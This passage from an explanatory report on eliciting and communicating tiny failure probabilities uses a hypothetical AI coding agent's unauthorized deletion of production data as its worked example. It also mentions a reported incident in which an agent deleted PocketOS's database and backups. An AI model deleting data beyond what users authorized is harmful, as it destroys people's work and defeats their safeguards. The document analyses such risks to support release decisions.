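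For the two rarest conditions, dental problems and influenza, the most accurate average estimates came from people who knew the number of cases and estimated the number of deaths. The coding agent's developer can similarly ask, "Of next year's 20 million tasks, how many will end in an unauthorized, irreversible deletion?" These results support the format only modestly, because a typical single answer was still wrong by a factor of ten, hardly better than with deaths per 100,000. The number of cases was also useful information in itself, and some other groups lacked it. Only these two conditions had actual rates below one in 10,000.

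The conditions came out in a similar order on all four questions, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83, so even a poor scale may be good enough for deciding which of several failures to investigate first. But whether to release the coding agent depends on the absolute rate, which differed between scales.

In a second experiment, people learned the correct values after answering and took a surprise recall test an hour later. The group whose original answers were worst remembered the correct values best. People may therefore be able to learn an answer format they first use badly, which is somewhat encouraging for a developer who wants to train a panel to use a logarithmic scale.

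The range of answers on offer can also shift estimates. In *Accidents, Disease, and the Greenhouse Effect*, 146 members of the public estimated the number of deaths from 20 causes by choosing among categories. Those given a low range of categories gave lower estimates than those given a high range. The choice of endpoints on a logarithmic line may have a similar effect. An engineer may put the agent at −6 on a line that stops at −8 and at −8 on a line that runs to −12, because both marks are near the same part of the line. The developer can check for this by giving different ranges to different members of a panel.

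### A formula for compressed answers

Fischhoff and MacGregor's respondents generally overestimated the lowest death rates and underestimated the highest. Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, describe the same tendency in judgements of how many people die from various causes. Psychologists often model it as a straight line in log-odds. If p is the true probability, s the stated one, and λ the log-odds, the linear-in-log-odds model is

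λ(s) = γ λ(p) + (1−γ) λ(p₀).

The slope γ measures how strongly stated probabilities respond to true ones. At γ = 1 there is no distortion. When γ is between 0 and 1, answers move towards p₀, the one probability that people state correctly, so people overstate probabilities below p₀ and understate those above it.

Suppose that γ is 0.6 and p₀ is 50%, which has log-odds of 0. A true failure probability of one in a million then produces an answer of

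0.6 × (−6) = −3.6,

or about one in 4,000. An engineer with this distortion would predict 5,000 deletions a year when the true expectation is 20. If p₀ were one in 1,000, the stated log-odds would be −3.6 + 0.4 × (−3) = −4.8, or about one in 63,000, and the prediction would be about 320 deletions. The value of p₀ therefore matters as much as the slope, and nobody can read either of them off a single answer.

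The formula from the chip experiments is a special case of this model, with k as the slope and p₀ at 50%, because both bags were equally likely at the start. Individual students' slopes in those experiments ranged from 0.15 to 0.76. For Fischhoff and MacGregor's respondents who estimated deaths from a known number of cases, the slope was about 0.78, measured on the logarithm of the rate, which is nearly the same as log-odds for rare events. These differences show that the slope γ depends on the task and the group of people.

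Running the formula backwards to correct the engineer's answer makes sense only if the developer has measured the same person's slope on events of similar rarity whose frequencies are known. With γ = 0.6 and p₀ = 50%, "one in 4,000" becomes one in a million, but if the slope is really 0.7, it becomes one in 140,000. An error of 0.1 in the slope therefore changes the corrected figure by a factor of seven. *Odds Versus Probabilities for Categorical Events* reports that some people gave overly extreme answers, which suggests that the slope could even be above 1. Without measurements of the person's slope, the formula is more useful as a warning that "one in 4,000" from an untrained respondent may be a weak sign of something much rarer.

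A logarithmic scale gives people room to express small probabilities, but it does not make γ equal to 1, because their beliefs may still be compressed.

### Magnifiers and logarithmic lines

The magnifier scale is a compromise that keeps the familiar line from 0% to 100% but adds a drawing of a magnifying glass, which expands the part between 0% and 1% into a logarithmic scale. Its designers tested it on 207 people (100 veterans and family members, and 107 university faculty and students). Each person estimated the chances of six events on the magnifier scale, two ordinary lines and a "1 in x" scale, then repeated the task about two weeks later.

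The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was one in 100 on an ordinary line and one in 100,000 on the magnifier. The second figure is surely closer to the truth, since far fewer than one parent in 100 has sextuplets. The designers checked whether each scale ranked the six events as people ranked them directly, whether answers stayed stable over the two weeks, and whether people could use the scale. They did not compare the answers with actual frequencies. On their criteria, the magnifier performed about as well as the ordinary lines, with a rank correlation of 0.72 and a retest correlation of 0.55. "1 in x" performed worst on every criterion, which is consistent with the poor results for "survivors per death".

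*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) tested a later version of the magnifier scale in an online survey of a nationally representative Dutch sample. The survey asked about the chances of dying, catching influenza and other health events. It randomly assigned people to type a percentage, mark an ordinary line, or mark a line on which a magnifier appeared after a click. Both lines reduced the number of people who answered exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially among people who were weak with numbers. This is useful for rare failures, because an expert's answer of 0% is not a usable estimate.

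Answers on the two lines also seemed slightly more valid, meaning that they correlated better with people's health behavior and later outcomes. This correlation can be high even if every estimate is ten times too large. People liked the ordinary line best, so the magnifier was not the best on every measure, even among its intended users.

*The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch, 2013) provides more direct evidence that numbers are more accurate than vaguer scales. It compared two rating scales, a visual line and two numerical formats in tasks with known probabilities. The numerical formats were generally best at tracking differences between probabilities and at matching the true values. All the formats did better when people saw the information as a pictograph. Some errors that seem to come from the scale therefore come from misunderstanding the information,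 and a clear summary of the agent's test results could help an expert more than switching from odds to percentages.

In a rare large survey to use a logarithmic scale, *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2020) asked 1,848 homeowners how often their house would flood. Homeowners answered on a logarithmic scale of return periods (the average number of years between floods) or ticked a separate box for "never". Many overestimated the probability relative to their area's official safety standard, which was one flood in either 1,250 or 2,000 years. These standards are design targets, so the true flood rates may differ. Nobody answered the same question on a percentage scale, so we can't tell whether the logarithmic scale made the overestimation smaller or larger.

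Mol and colleagues chose this scale, reasoning that logarithmic scales are the most valid, usable and reliable for probabilities below 1%. In the designers' own test, however, the magnifier roughly tied with ordinary lines on all three measures. Its clear advantage was that it let people express a very small number at all.

Specialists have trouble with bare scales too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes questioning two cancer specialists for a statistical model of oesophageal tumours. The specialists got very little help from a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1, and when they put several estimates on one line, they tended to space the marks attractively. They also found it difficult or impossible to imagine 100 patients with a particular rare combination of features. A vertical scale with both numbers and words worked much better, and they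 gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. This evidence covers only ease of use for two people, and most of the scale's labels were far above 1%. It still suggests asking the coding agent's engineers to estimate deletions per year, which they can picture, rather than to imagine a million tasks.

### How readers react to one in X

People react differently to "1 in 200" and "5 in 1,000", even though the two are equal. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues asked 63 patients of an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya with one of those two risks of malaria. On a seven-point scale from extremely low to extremely high, patients rated the risk 3.8 on average when it was written as "1 in 200" and 3.1 when it was written as "5 in 1,000". Those given "1 in 200" also found the risk more worrying (5.2 versus 4.2).

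The effect appeared again in 80 adults who read about hepatitis A, and in 100 adults who read about a risk of 1 in 12 or 10 in 120. It did not appear when neither ratio had a numerator of 1, as with 3 in 48 and 10 in 160, so the size of the denominator cannot explain it. The effect remained when the risk was described as drawing a red ball from a jar of white ones, but a picture with one icon for each person, colored to show who was affected, removed it.

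In *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, Savadori and Pighin looked for the cause of the 1-in-X effect in ten preregistered experiments in 2025. Each experiment had between 125 and 342 participants, and nearly all of them compared 1 in 50 with 20 in 1,000. One candidate explanation was empathy with the single victim, but neither people's general level of empathy nor instructions to take the victim's perspective changed the effect. People found 1 in 50 easier to picture than 20 in 1,000, and found it easier to think of real examples, but 3 in 50 had no such advantage over 60 in 1,000.

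The effect seems well established, but its cause is less certain. Savadori and Pighin conclude that ease of imagining is the main explanation. However, the effect did not change when they asked people to visualize the affected group, or when they used a well-known disease, COVID-19, instead of an obscure one. People also took equally long to produce an example for either ratio.

Ratings such as "extremely low" have no correct value, so these experiments show only that the format changes people's impressions. *"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) tested accuracy in five experiments with 975 people, some of whom read risks such as 1 in 13 while others read equivalents such as 7 in 91. It concludes that, overall, people overestimate probabilities more when they read them as 1 in X. The difference was clear on a verbal scale. On numerical scales, it went in the same direction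 in all four experiments that used them but was statistically significant in only one. The format therefore causes a real error, but the error appears more reliably in people's impressions than in the numbers they write down.

Ratio bias, an older finding studied by Denes-Raj and colleagues, appears to contradict this. People judge an unlikely event to be less likely when the ratio has smaller numbers, so they consider 1 in 20 less likely than 10 in 200, which is the opposite of the one-in-X effect. Sirota and colleagues point to a difference in method, since ratio bias typically appears when people compare two ratios side by side, and the one-in-X effect when they judge one ratio alone.

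Both situations occur in reports on AI models. A manager who reads only that the coding agent's failure probability is "1 in a million" may be more alarmed than if they had read "20 in 20 million". In a table comparing two versions of the agent, the same manager may think "10 in a million" is worse than "1 in 100,000". Using one denominator throughout the table prevents the second mistake.

People also tend to judge severe outcomes more likely than mild ones. *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola* reports this bias in two preregistered experiments with 1,318 people. The one-in-X effect was the same size for both kinds of outcome, so the two biases added up. Both will affect readers of a report that gives the probability of a catastrophe as "1 in X". The format may matter less when one option is clearly better. Pighin (2023) found that it could sway choices between a sure loss and a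 gamble, but had no influence when one was better by a wider margin.

This evidence does not show how people read one in a million. The smallest probability Pighin and colleagues tested was 1 in 200, and most of Savadori and Pighin's experiments used 1 in 50. People can picture a room of 50 people but may not be able to picture either a million tasks or 20 million. If ease of imagining does cause the effect, the effect could be weaker at such small probabilities.

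### Numbers and verbal labels

Many organizations prefer words to numbers. NATO's intelligence doctrine uses five terms with fixed ranges: "unlikely" means 10% to 40%, for example, and "likely" means 60% to 90%. A single term covers every probability below 10%, so the same term would describe a coding agent that deletes data once in 100 tasks and one that does so once in 100 million.

Even for larger probabilities, people often ignore the official meaning of a phrase. When people read sentences from climate change reports, their interpretations were closer to the intended numerical range if it was printed beside the phrase than if it was given in a separate table. This result held in samples from 24 countries. Adding a phrase to a number can also mislead readers. People overestimated the risk of a cancer treatment's side effects far more when they read "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when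 they read the number alone. These studies tested only whether readers understood the intended meaning, so the writer's estimate could still be wrong.

Specialists also interpret these words in their own way. The scale for the two cancer specialists placed "improbable" at about 15%, based on earlier studies of how people use the word. The specialists took it to mean 5% or less, because oncologists rarely tell a patient that anything is impossible. An engineer's "extremely unlikely" is no more reliable as an input to a release decision. If the developer wants such words in the report, they should follow the number, and no probability should be given in words alone.

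### Matching the scale to the person

Very little of this evidence covers probabilities below one in 10,000. Among the comparisons with known answers, two of Fischhoff and MacGregor's conditions do, and the chip game does only when one color leads by 11 or more. The magnifier experiment showed that people will state a probability of one in 100,000 when the scale has room for it, but did not show that they can distinguish that from one in a million. The choice of scale for the coding agent therefore rests partly on arithmetic, which rules out whole percentages, and partly on experiments with much more common events.

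A reasonable procedure is to have each engineer mark an estimate on a logarithmic line labelled in ordinary ratios, then show the engineer that estimate as a yearly count. An engineer who marks one in 100,000 would see "about 200 deletions a year" and could revise the mark. The developer should record both the original and the revised answers. The two forms have different weaknesses, so a difference between the answers is a useful warning. None of the experiments here tested this combination.

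Reports should give the yearly count of failures first, with the probability per task beside it. Percentages tend to make a risk seem smaller than counts do, so showing only one form biases the reader's impression.

| Scale | Suitable respondents | Suitable readers | Main error to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Anyone, for probabilities above about 1% | General readers, for probabilities above about 1% | Answers of 0% or 1% for anything rare, and misplaced zeros |
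| One-in-X | Specialists who already work with such ratios | Readers of a single risk, if a yearly count stands beside it | Forgetting that a larger X means a smaller risk, and an exaggerated impression |
| Frequency in the actual workload | Engineers and operators who know the number of tasks | Managers, customers and the public | A denominator too small for the failure, such as 10,000 tasks |
| Odds | People with practice in betting or statistics | Technical readers | Reversed odds, overly extreme answers, and copying a ratio from the test log |
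| Log-odds, or a line with ratios at equal logarithmic steps | Experts with some training and feedback | Analysts who will compare or combine estimates | Tenfold slips, no place for "never", and influence from the ends of the line |
| Verbal label | Nobody, for probabilities this small | Any reader, but only after a number | One phrase covering rates that differ a millionfold |

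## Giving people reference events, and how these anchor answers

An engineer who marks one in a million on a logarithmic line may have little sense of how rare that is. Reference events, which have known probabilities (death by lightning, for example), give the engineer something to compare the probability of a deletion with. But they may also pull the engineer's answer towards the listed probabilities. The most dramatic evidence of this effect comes from a survey about human extinction.

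### The public survey

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) spent four months estimating threats to humanity and trying, with little success, to change one another's minds (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The institute also put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited online, who answered in percentages.

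It then surveyed the same sample again with a different question. This time, people first saw ten reference events, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, percentage | Public, one-in-X after reference events |
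|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. If the coding agent's engineers lowered their estimate by the same factor, it would go from one in 10,000 to one in six billion, and they would expect one deletion every 300 years instead of 2,000 a year.

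The median for AI was 0.4 times the median for all causes in the first survey and 0.5 times in the second, so the ratio hardly changed. People seem to have had a fairly stable opinion about how the two risks compare, but not about how large either is.

A few extremely low answers cannot explain the drop, because a median falls to 1 in 30 million only if at least half the respondents give an answer that low or lower. Such answers do matter in research on a related effect, in which people judge an outcome less likely after learning the small probability of each path to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, found that a small subset of people with extremely low answers had produced much of that effect.

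The survey doesn't show which median is closer to the truth. Asking for a percentage may itself prompt people to choose a number between 1 and 99. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, Karger says the drop should also make people more cautious about relying on the experts' and superforecasters' figures, since the public had started with similar ones. At the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the exercise with either group. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect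 could still be large. A thousandfold drop would turn the experts' 3% for AI into about one in 33,000.

### Separating the scale from the reference events

The second survey changed the response scale and added reference events at the same time, so nobody can tell which of them lowered the answers. It also asked people a question they had answered before, which may have led some to reconsider. An experiment with four randomly assigned groups would separate these influences. The survey supplies something like two of the four cells, shown here as the base-10 log-odds of the median for AI:

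| | No reference events | Reference events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | −1.7 | unknown |
| One-in-X | unknown | −7.5 |

Let s be the effect of switching to one-in-X without reference events, r the effect of adding reference events to a percentage question, and i any extra effect of doing both. Ignoring the effect of asking twice, the survey establishes only that

s + r + i = −5.8.

The whole drop could come from the scale alone or the reference events alone, or the two could have a large effect only in combination. Filling the two empty cells would give s and r, and i would follow by subtraction. Each person should answer once, and the events should appear in the same form as the answer, so the percentage group would see lightning's probability as 0.0003%. The percentage box must also accept that many decimal places. If individual answers have a standard deviation of two powers of ten,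 200 people per group would give a standard error of 0.2 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.6, for the difference between two groups' averages. That is precise enough to identify what caused a drop of nearly six powers of ten.

The scale alone might explain a good part of the survey's drop. In the magnifier experiment, which gave people no reference events, the median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was a thousand times lower on the magnifier than on an ordinary line. That is about half of the survey's drop, measured in powers of ten.

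In a later survey, the institute removed the lowest reference events. Several respondents then chose the lowest remaining number for AI-caused extinction. According to Karger, these people may be badly calibrated, or they may simply mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, the number only means "very low" and would change again with a different list. Karger gives no count beyond "several", so this is a reason to test for the problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

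The original medians are open to the same suspicion. Both were only slightly lower than the 1 in 10 million for the newborn president.

### Evidence that a comparison can help

People also use numbers loosely when they have nothing to compare them with. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at "maybe like 15%". A list of known risks might have helped her notice that 15% is about the chance of rolling a six with one die.

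Karger tried the method on Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed lower than one in a million. Karger then said that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that few people die from lightning nowadays and that allergies to stings are probably more common, and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the correct figure as about 1 in 50,000, which means the first guess was off by a factor of at least 20 and the second by a factor of 1.4.

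Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, does not fully explain that improvement. Anchoring alone would have moved Rodriguez's answer towards the lightning figure but not past it, and Rodriguez had a reason for going past it. Still, this was one person answering one question, and Karger says nobody yet knows whether the method helps on average.

The exchange also shows how a reference event can mislead. Rodriguez asked whether the question was about a whole lifetime, and Karger's reply mentioned deaths in a specific year. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) used American statistics in which venomous bites and stings killed 48 people a year out of 205 million, or about one in 4.3 million. Over 70 years that comes to roughly one in 61,000. Rodriguez's first answer was therefore reasonable for a single year, and the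 second for a lifetime. The lightning figure may have corrected the time period Rodriguez was using more than any belief about how often bees kill people.

In those statistics, lightning killed 107 people a year, more than twice as many as bites and stings. A reference probability needs a date as well as a unit, because anyone who used a lightning figure from the 1970s and reasoned as Rodriguez did would have got the order wrong.

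### Evidence that reference events only anchor

Lichtenstein and colleagues tested the effect of different starting figures in one of their experiments on causes of death. They asked 74 people, recruited through a campus newspaper, how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were about right.

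The group that started from 50,000 gave higher average estimates (geometric means) for 34 of the 41 causes. For the typical cause, its average was about twice the other group's.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Estimate after "50,000" | Estimate after "1,000" | Ratio of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by vitamins | 1 | 237 | 44 | 5.4 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | 4.3 |
| Venomous bite or sting | 48 | 535 | 233 | 2.3 |
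| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 2.3 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 | 1.2 |

The starting figure affected estimates most for very rare causes, which is a problem for anyone asking about one-in-a-million probabilities. Both groups greatly overestimated those causes, so the lower starting figure made estimates more accurate. It made them less accurate for causes that people underestimate, such as homicide. A low reference event therefore improves answers only when people would otherwise guess too high, and nobody knows in advance whether they would for a new AI model.

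The two groups ranked the causes in almost the same order, and the logarithms of their average estimates had a correlation of 0.98. As in the extinction survey, relative estimates varied less than absolute ones.

However, a fiftyfold difference in the starting figure changed the typical estimate by only a factor of two, and the largest change was little more than fivefold. If the low reference events produced most of the 600,000-fold drop in the extinction survey, they had a far stronger effect there. That could happen, since people have at least heard of deaths from homicide but know almost nothing that would tie extinction to a particular number. Alternatively, the change of scale may have caused much of the drop.

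### The experiment led by Pavel Atanasov

Researchers can test whether reference events improve accuracy or only shift answers by asking about events whose frequencies are known. Karger suggests asking people for the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge, randomly varying the form of the question, and comparing the answers with the statistics. If a list of reference events only anchors people, their answers will move towards the probabilities on the list, wherever the truth lies. If it improves accuracy, errors will shrink both for events that people overestimate and for those they underestimate.

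In 2024 Karger described a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as saying that some question formats were producing more accurate forecasts at low probabilities than others. The team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the pattern would hold. Karger did not say which formats were doing better, and the full results still appear to be unpublished more than two years later, so the choice of reference events rests mainly on indirect evidence.

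*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper written to plan such tournaments, warns that people give near-zero probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and otherwise tend to ignore them. It proposes ways to avoid tiny probabilities, one of which is to fix the probability and ask for the quantity. The coding agent's developer could ask, "What number of deletions next year do you think we have only a 5% chance of exceeding?" An engineer who answers 40 has implied a rate of two deletions per million tasks without having to estimate that fraction directly. Numbers mentioned earlier in the conversation can still anchor the engineer's answer.

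### Building a reference list for the coding agent

The developer should first ask each engineer for an estimate without showing any reference events. An empty "1 in ___" box is better for this than a labelled line, because the labels are themselves numbers that can anchor the answer. The engineer should then see the list of reference events and answer again. If the engineer saw the list first, the developer couldn't find out what the engineer would have said without it.

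The events should use the same unit as the question. The agent's failure probability is per task, so chances per deal or per ticket are a better match than chances per lifetime. Games of chance also have exact probabilities that do not go out of date:

| Reference event | Probability | Equivalent in 20 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Double six with two dice | 1 in 36 | about 560,000 deletions a year |
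| Four of a kind in a five-card deal | 1 in 4,165 | about 4,800 a year |
| Seventeen heads in a row | 1 in 131,072 | about 150 a year |
| Royal flush in a five-card deal | 1 in 649,740 | about 31 a year |
| Twenty-four heads in a row | 1 in 17 million | about 1.2 a year |
| Thirty heads in a row | 1 in 1.1 billion | one in 54 years |
| Two royal flushes in two deals | 1 in 422 billion | one in 21,000 years |

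This list extends far beyond the plausible range in both directions, so that an engineer whose estimate is one in a hundred million does not have to choose the last line. It should also offer "rarer than all of these", followed by a box for a number. The developer should record an answer at the end of the list as "this rare or rarer". If more than half the panel answers that way, the panel's median is only an upper limit.

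Dice and cards have no connection to software, so they are neutral but rather unhelpful reference events. The agent's milder failures with measured rates, such as edits outside the requested folder, give an engineer more to reason from. They belong in a second list because they provide evidence about the agent as well as a sense of scale. Hypothetical bets seem less promising. When van der Gaag and colleagues asked their two cancer specialists to compare lotteries, the specialists often found the lotteries very hard to imagine because they involved rare or unethical situations.

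Half the engineers, chosen at random, should get a list that stops at thirty heads, and the other half should get the full list. If the second group's answers are much lower, the list's endpoint is affecting them. A small panel will detect only a strong effect. With six engineers in each half and a standard deviation of one power of ten, the standard error of the difference is nearly 0.6 of a power of ten, so even a tenfold effect could be missed. The developer could test the lists on a larger group of staff first.

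The report should give both answers, for example "median one in 50,000 before the reference events, one in two million after", and the list of events each group saw. Averaging the two answers would hide a fortyfold disagreement. If the second answer shifts with the endpoint of the list, it deserves little weight.

### From extinction to deletion rates

Extinction is a unique event, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues point out that unique events offer no comparable cases to count. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes in general. But the coding agent's engineers have logs, incidents and 30,000 test results, so they should be harder to anchor than people guessing about the year 2100.

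The clean test limits how far a high-probability reference event could reasonably pull an engineer's estimate up. It wouldn't prevent the more dangerous error of lowering the estimate too far, such as moving from one in a million to one in a billion after seeing a list of very rare events.

The respondents also differed. The institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that experts and superforecasters substantially outperformed educated members of the public on 38 short-term questions from the tournament. Skill at short-term forecasting may not extend to estimating very small probabilities, though, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

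Karger proposes crossing the gap in steps, from this year's lightning deaths to the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now. Past data still help with the second estimate, but less. The coding agent's engineers could take similar steps, estimating first how often the current version makes a rare but measured mistake, then how often the next version will make it, and finally the rate of deletions. If reference events improve the first two estimates, the developer has some reason to use them for the third.

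## Collecting and pooling expert judgements

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. Feynman points out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

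By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if management's estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight had been right.

Averaging the two figures would have hidden that the people closest to the hardware were the most worried. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 200, and the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1 in 3,200. The coding agent's developer should therefore find out why its engineers disagree before pooling their answers.

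### Running the session

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed to know how often pipes and other parts of a reactor's cooling circuit break and let the water escape. There had been a few small breaks but no large ones, and the physics of crack growth was too complex to rely on calculation alone. The NRC therefore questioned a panel of experts and published the results in 2008 as *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829).

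A few panel members first calculated break frequencies for some well-defined base cases. The panelists then judged the frequency of other breaks as a ratio to a base case. People are better at this kind of judgement, since relative estimates varied much less than absolute ones in both the extinction survey and the experiments on causes of death. For each ratio, a panelist gave a middle value, with an even chance that the true ratio lay above it, and a lower and an upper bound, each with a 5% chance that the true ratio lay beyond it.

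| Step | The NRC's panel | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose experts | Twelve people from industry, consultancies, laboratories and foreign safety bodies | Engineers, database operators, recovery staff and an outsider with no stake in the release |
| Train them | Exercises in numerical judgement and a discussion of biases | Practice on failures whose rates the developer has measured |
| Split the failure | By pipe system, material and type of damage | By the steps between a task and lost data |
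| Question them separately | Day-long interviews | Private interviews, with a written reason for each number |
| Discuss | A joint meeting on the reasons and preliminary results | A meeting that starts with the widest disagreement |
| Question again | Changes allowed after the interview and after the meeting | A second private answer |
| Pool | Geometric mean, with other rules for comparison | A rule that suits the decision |

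Interviewing experts separately keeps them from anchoring on the first number a senior colleague mentions. They discuss their judgements afterwards because one engineer may know something the others don't, such as a customer setting that switches off backups.

Training is necessary because even experts are often far too sure of themselves. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were wrong 10% of the time. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration. They gave extreme odds less often, but 17% of their answers at odds of 50 to 1 or more were still wrong, when at most 2% should have been. In a separate study, seven internationally known geotechnical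 engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

The engineers therefore need practice as well as a lecture, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends practice in simulated worlds at judging probabilities below 1%. The developer could build one by planting faults at known rates in a simulated workload and letting the engineers compare their estimates with the fault counts. The NRC also corrected for overconfidence after the interviews, by widening the ranges of panelists who had been more certain than the panel as a whole. This at most roughly doubled the group's mean estimates.

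### From a task to lost data

The coding agent's developer can split a deletion into four steps. The probabilities below are hypothetical, and each is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability | Cases left in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds credentials that can delete production data | 1 in 50 | 400,000 |
| It issues a deletion command that the user did not authorize | 1 in 200 | 2,000 |
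| A second model that reviews commands lets it through | 1 in 10 | 200 |
| The customer cannot restore the data within 24 hours | 1 in 10 | 20 |

The failure probability per task is the product:

1/50 × 1/200 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10^-6.

None of the engineers has to judge a one-in-a-million event directly, and the developer can measure most of the steps. It can use logs to count how often the agent holds such credentials, planted commands to test the reviewer, and recovery drills to test the backups. If the 30,000 test tasks were representative, about 600 of them involved these credentials, and the expected number of attempted unauthorized deletions is about three, even though none succeeded. Three attempts in 600 tasks would give a 95% interval of about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 70 for the probability that the agent attempts such a deletion when it holds the credentials.

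But errors in the steps multiply. If each of the four probabilities is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of nine. If all four are three times too low, the product is 81 times too low.

The calculation also goes wrong if the engineers judge each safeguard separately, as though the others did not exist. Let a and b be the overall failure probabilities of the reviewer and the backups when the agent attempts a deletion, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. The chance that both fail is

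ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b)).

When a and b are both 1 in 10, this equals 0.01 + 0.09ρ. If the safeguards failed independently, both would fail in 1% of attempts, which gives the 20 deletions a year in the table. A correlation of only 0.2 would raise the joint failure rate to 2.8%, or 56 deletions a year. If the safeguards always failed together, there would be 200.

The same correlation increases the chance of joint failure by a much larger factor when each safeguard rarely fails on its own. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would both fail about once in a million attempts if their failures were independent, but about 200 times in a million at a correlation of 0.2.

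Such correlations usually have a physical or organizational cause. Slovic and colleagues cite the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted the backups, so one mistake defeated two layers of protection. The developer should therefore ask, "When the reviewer has let an unauthorized deletion through, how often will the customer be unable to restore the data?" At a correlation of 0.2, the right answer is 28%, although the backups fail in only 10% of all attempts.

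### Missing branches and long lists

The four steps describe only one way the agent could delete data. It might also write a clean-up script that destroys data a week later, or overwrite good data with an old copy. Engineers often show these possibilities in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes.

People are poor at noticing what a fault tree leaves out. In the best-known experiment, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978, people read a fault tree for a car that would not start and estimated the share of failures due to each branch, including one for "all other problems". Some saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. They should have assigned the share for those causes to "all other problems".

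| Group | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| Professional mechanics | 6% | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience but did only a little better than the students. Slovic and colleagues report that in a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of the original paper, adds that people judged a branch more important when the tree split it into two.

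Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect branches missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The remedy depends on the explanation, but asking each engineer to list routes to failure before seeing the developer's tree should help with at least the first and third.

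The students' mistake would have changed a total only modestly. Suppose the known routes to a deletion add up to one in a million per task. If other routes make up 14% of all deletions, the total is 1.2 in a million, and if they make up 47%, it is 1.9 in a million. That difference is small next to a thousandfold disagreement between experts. But everyone in the experiment knew cars. A new agent is less familiar, and it could have an unlisted route that is more common than all the listed ones together.

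Listing more ways a failure could happen can raise or lower the total probability that experts give it. Support theory, proposed by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, holds that people judge how likely an event is by the evidence its description brings to mind. It generally predicts that people will find "a deletion by command, by script or by a faulty restore" more likely than "a deletion", although the two cover the same cases.

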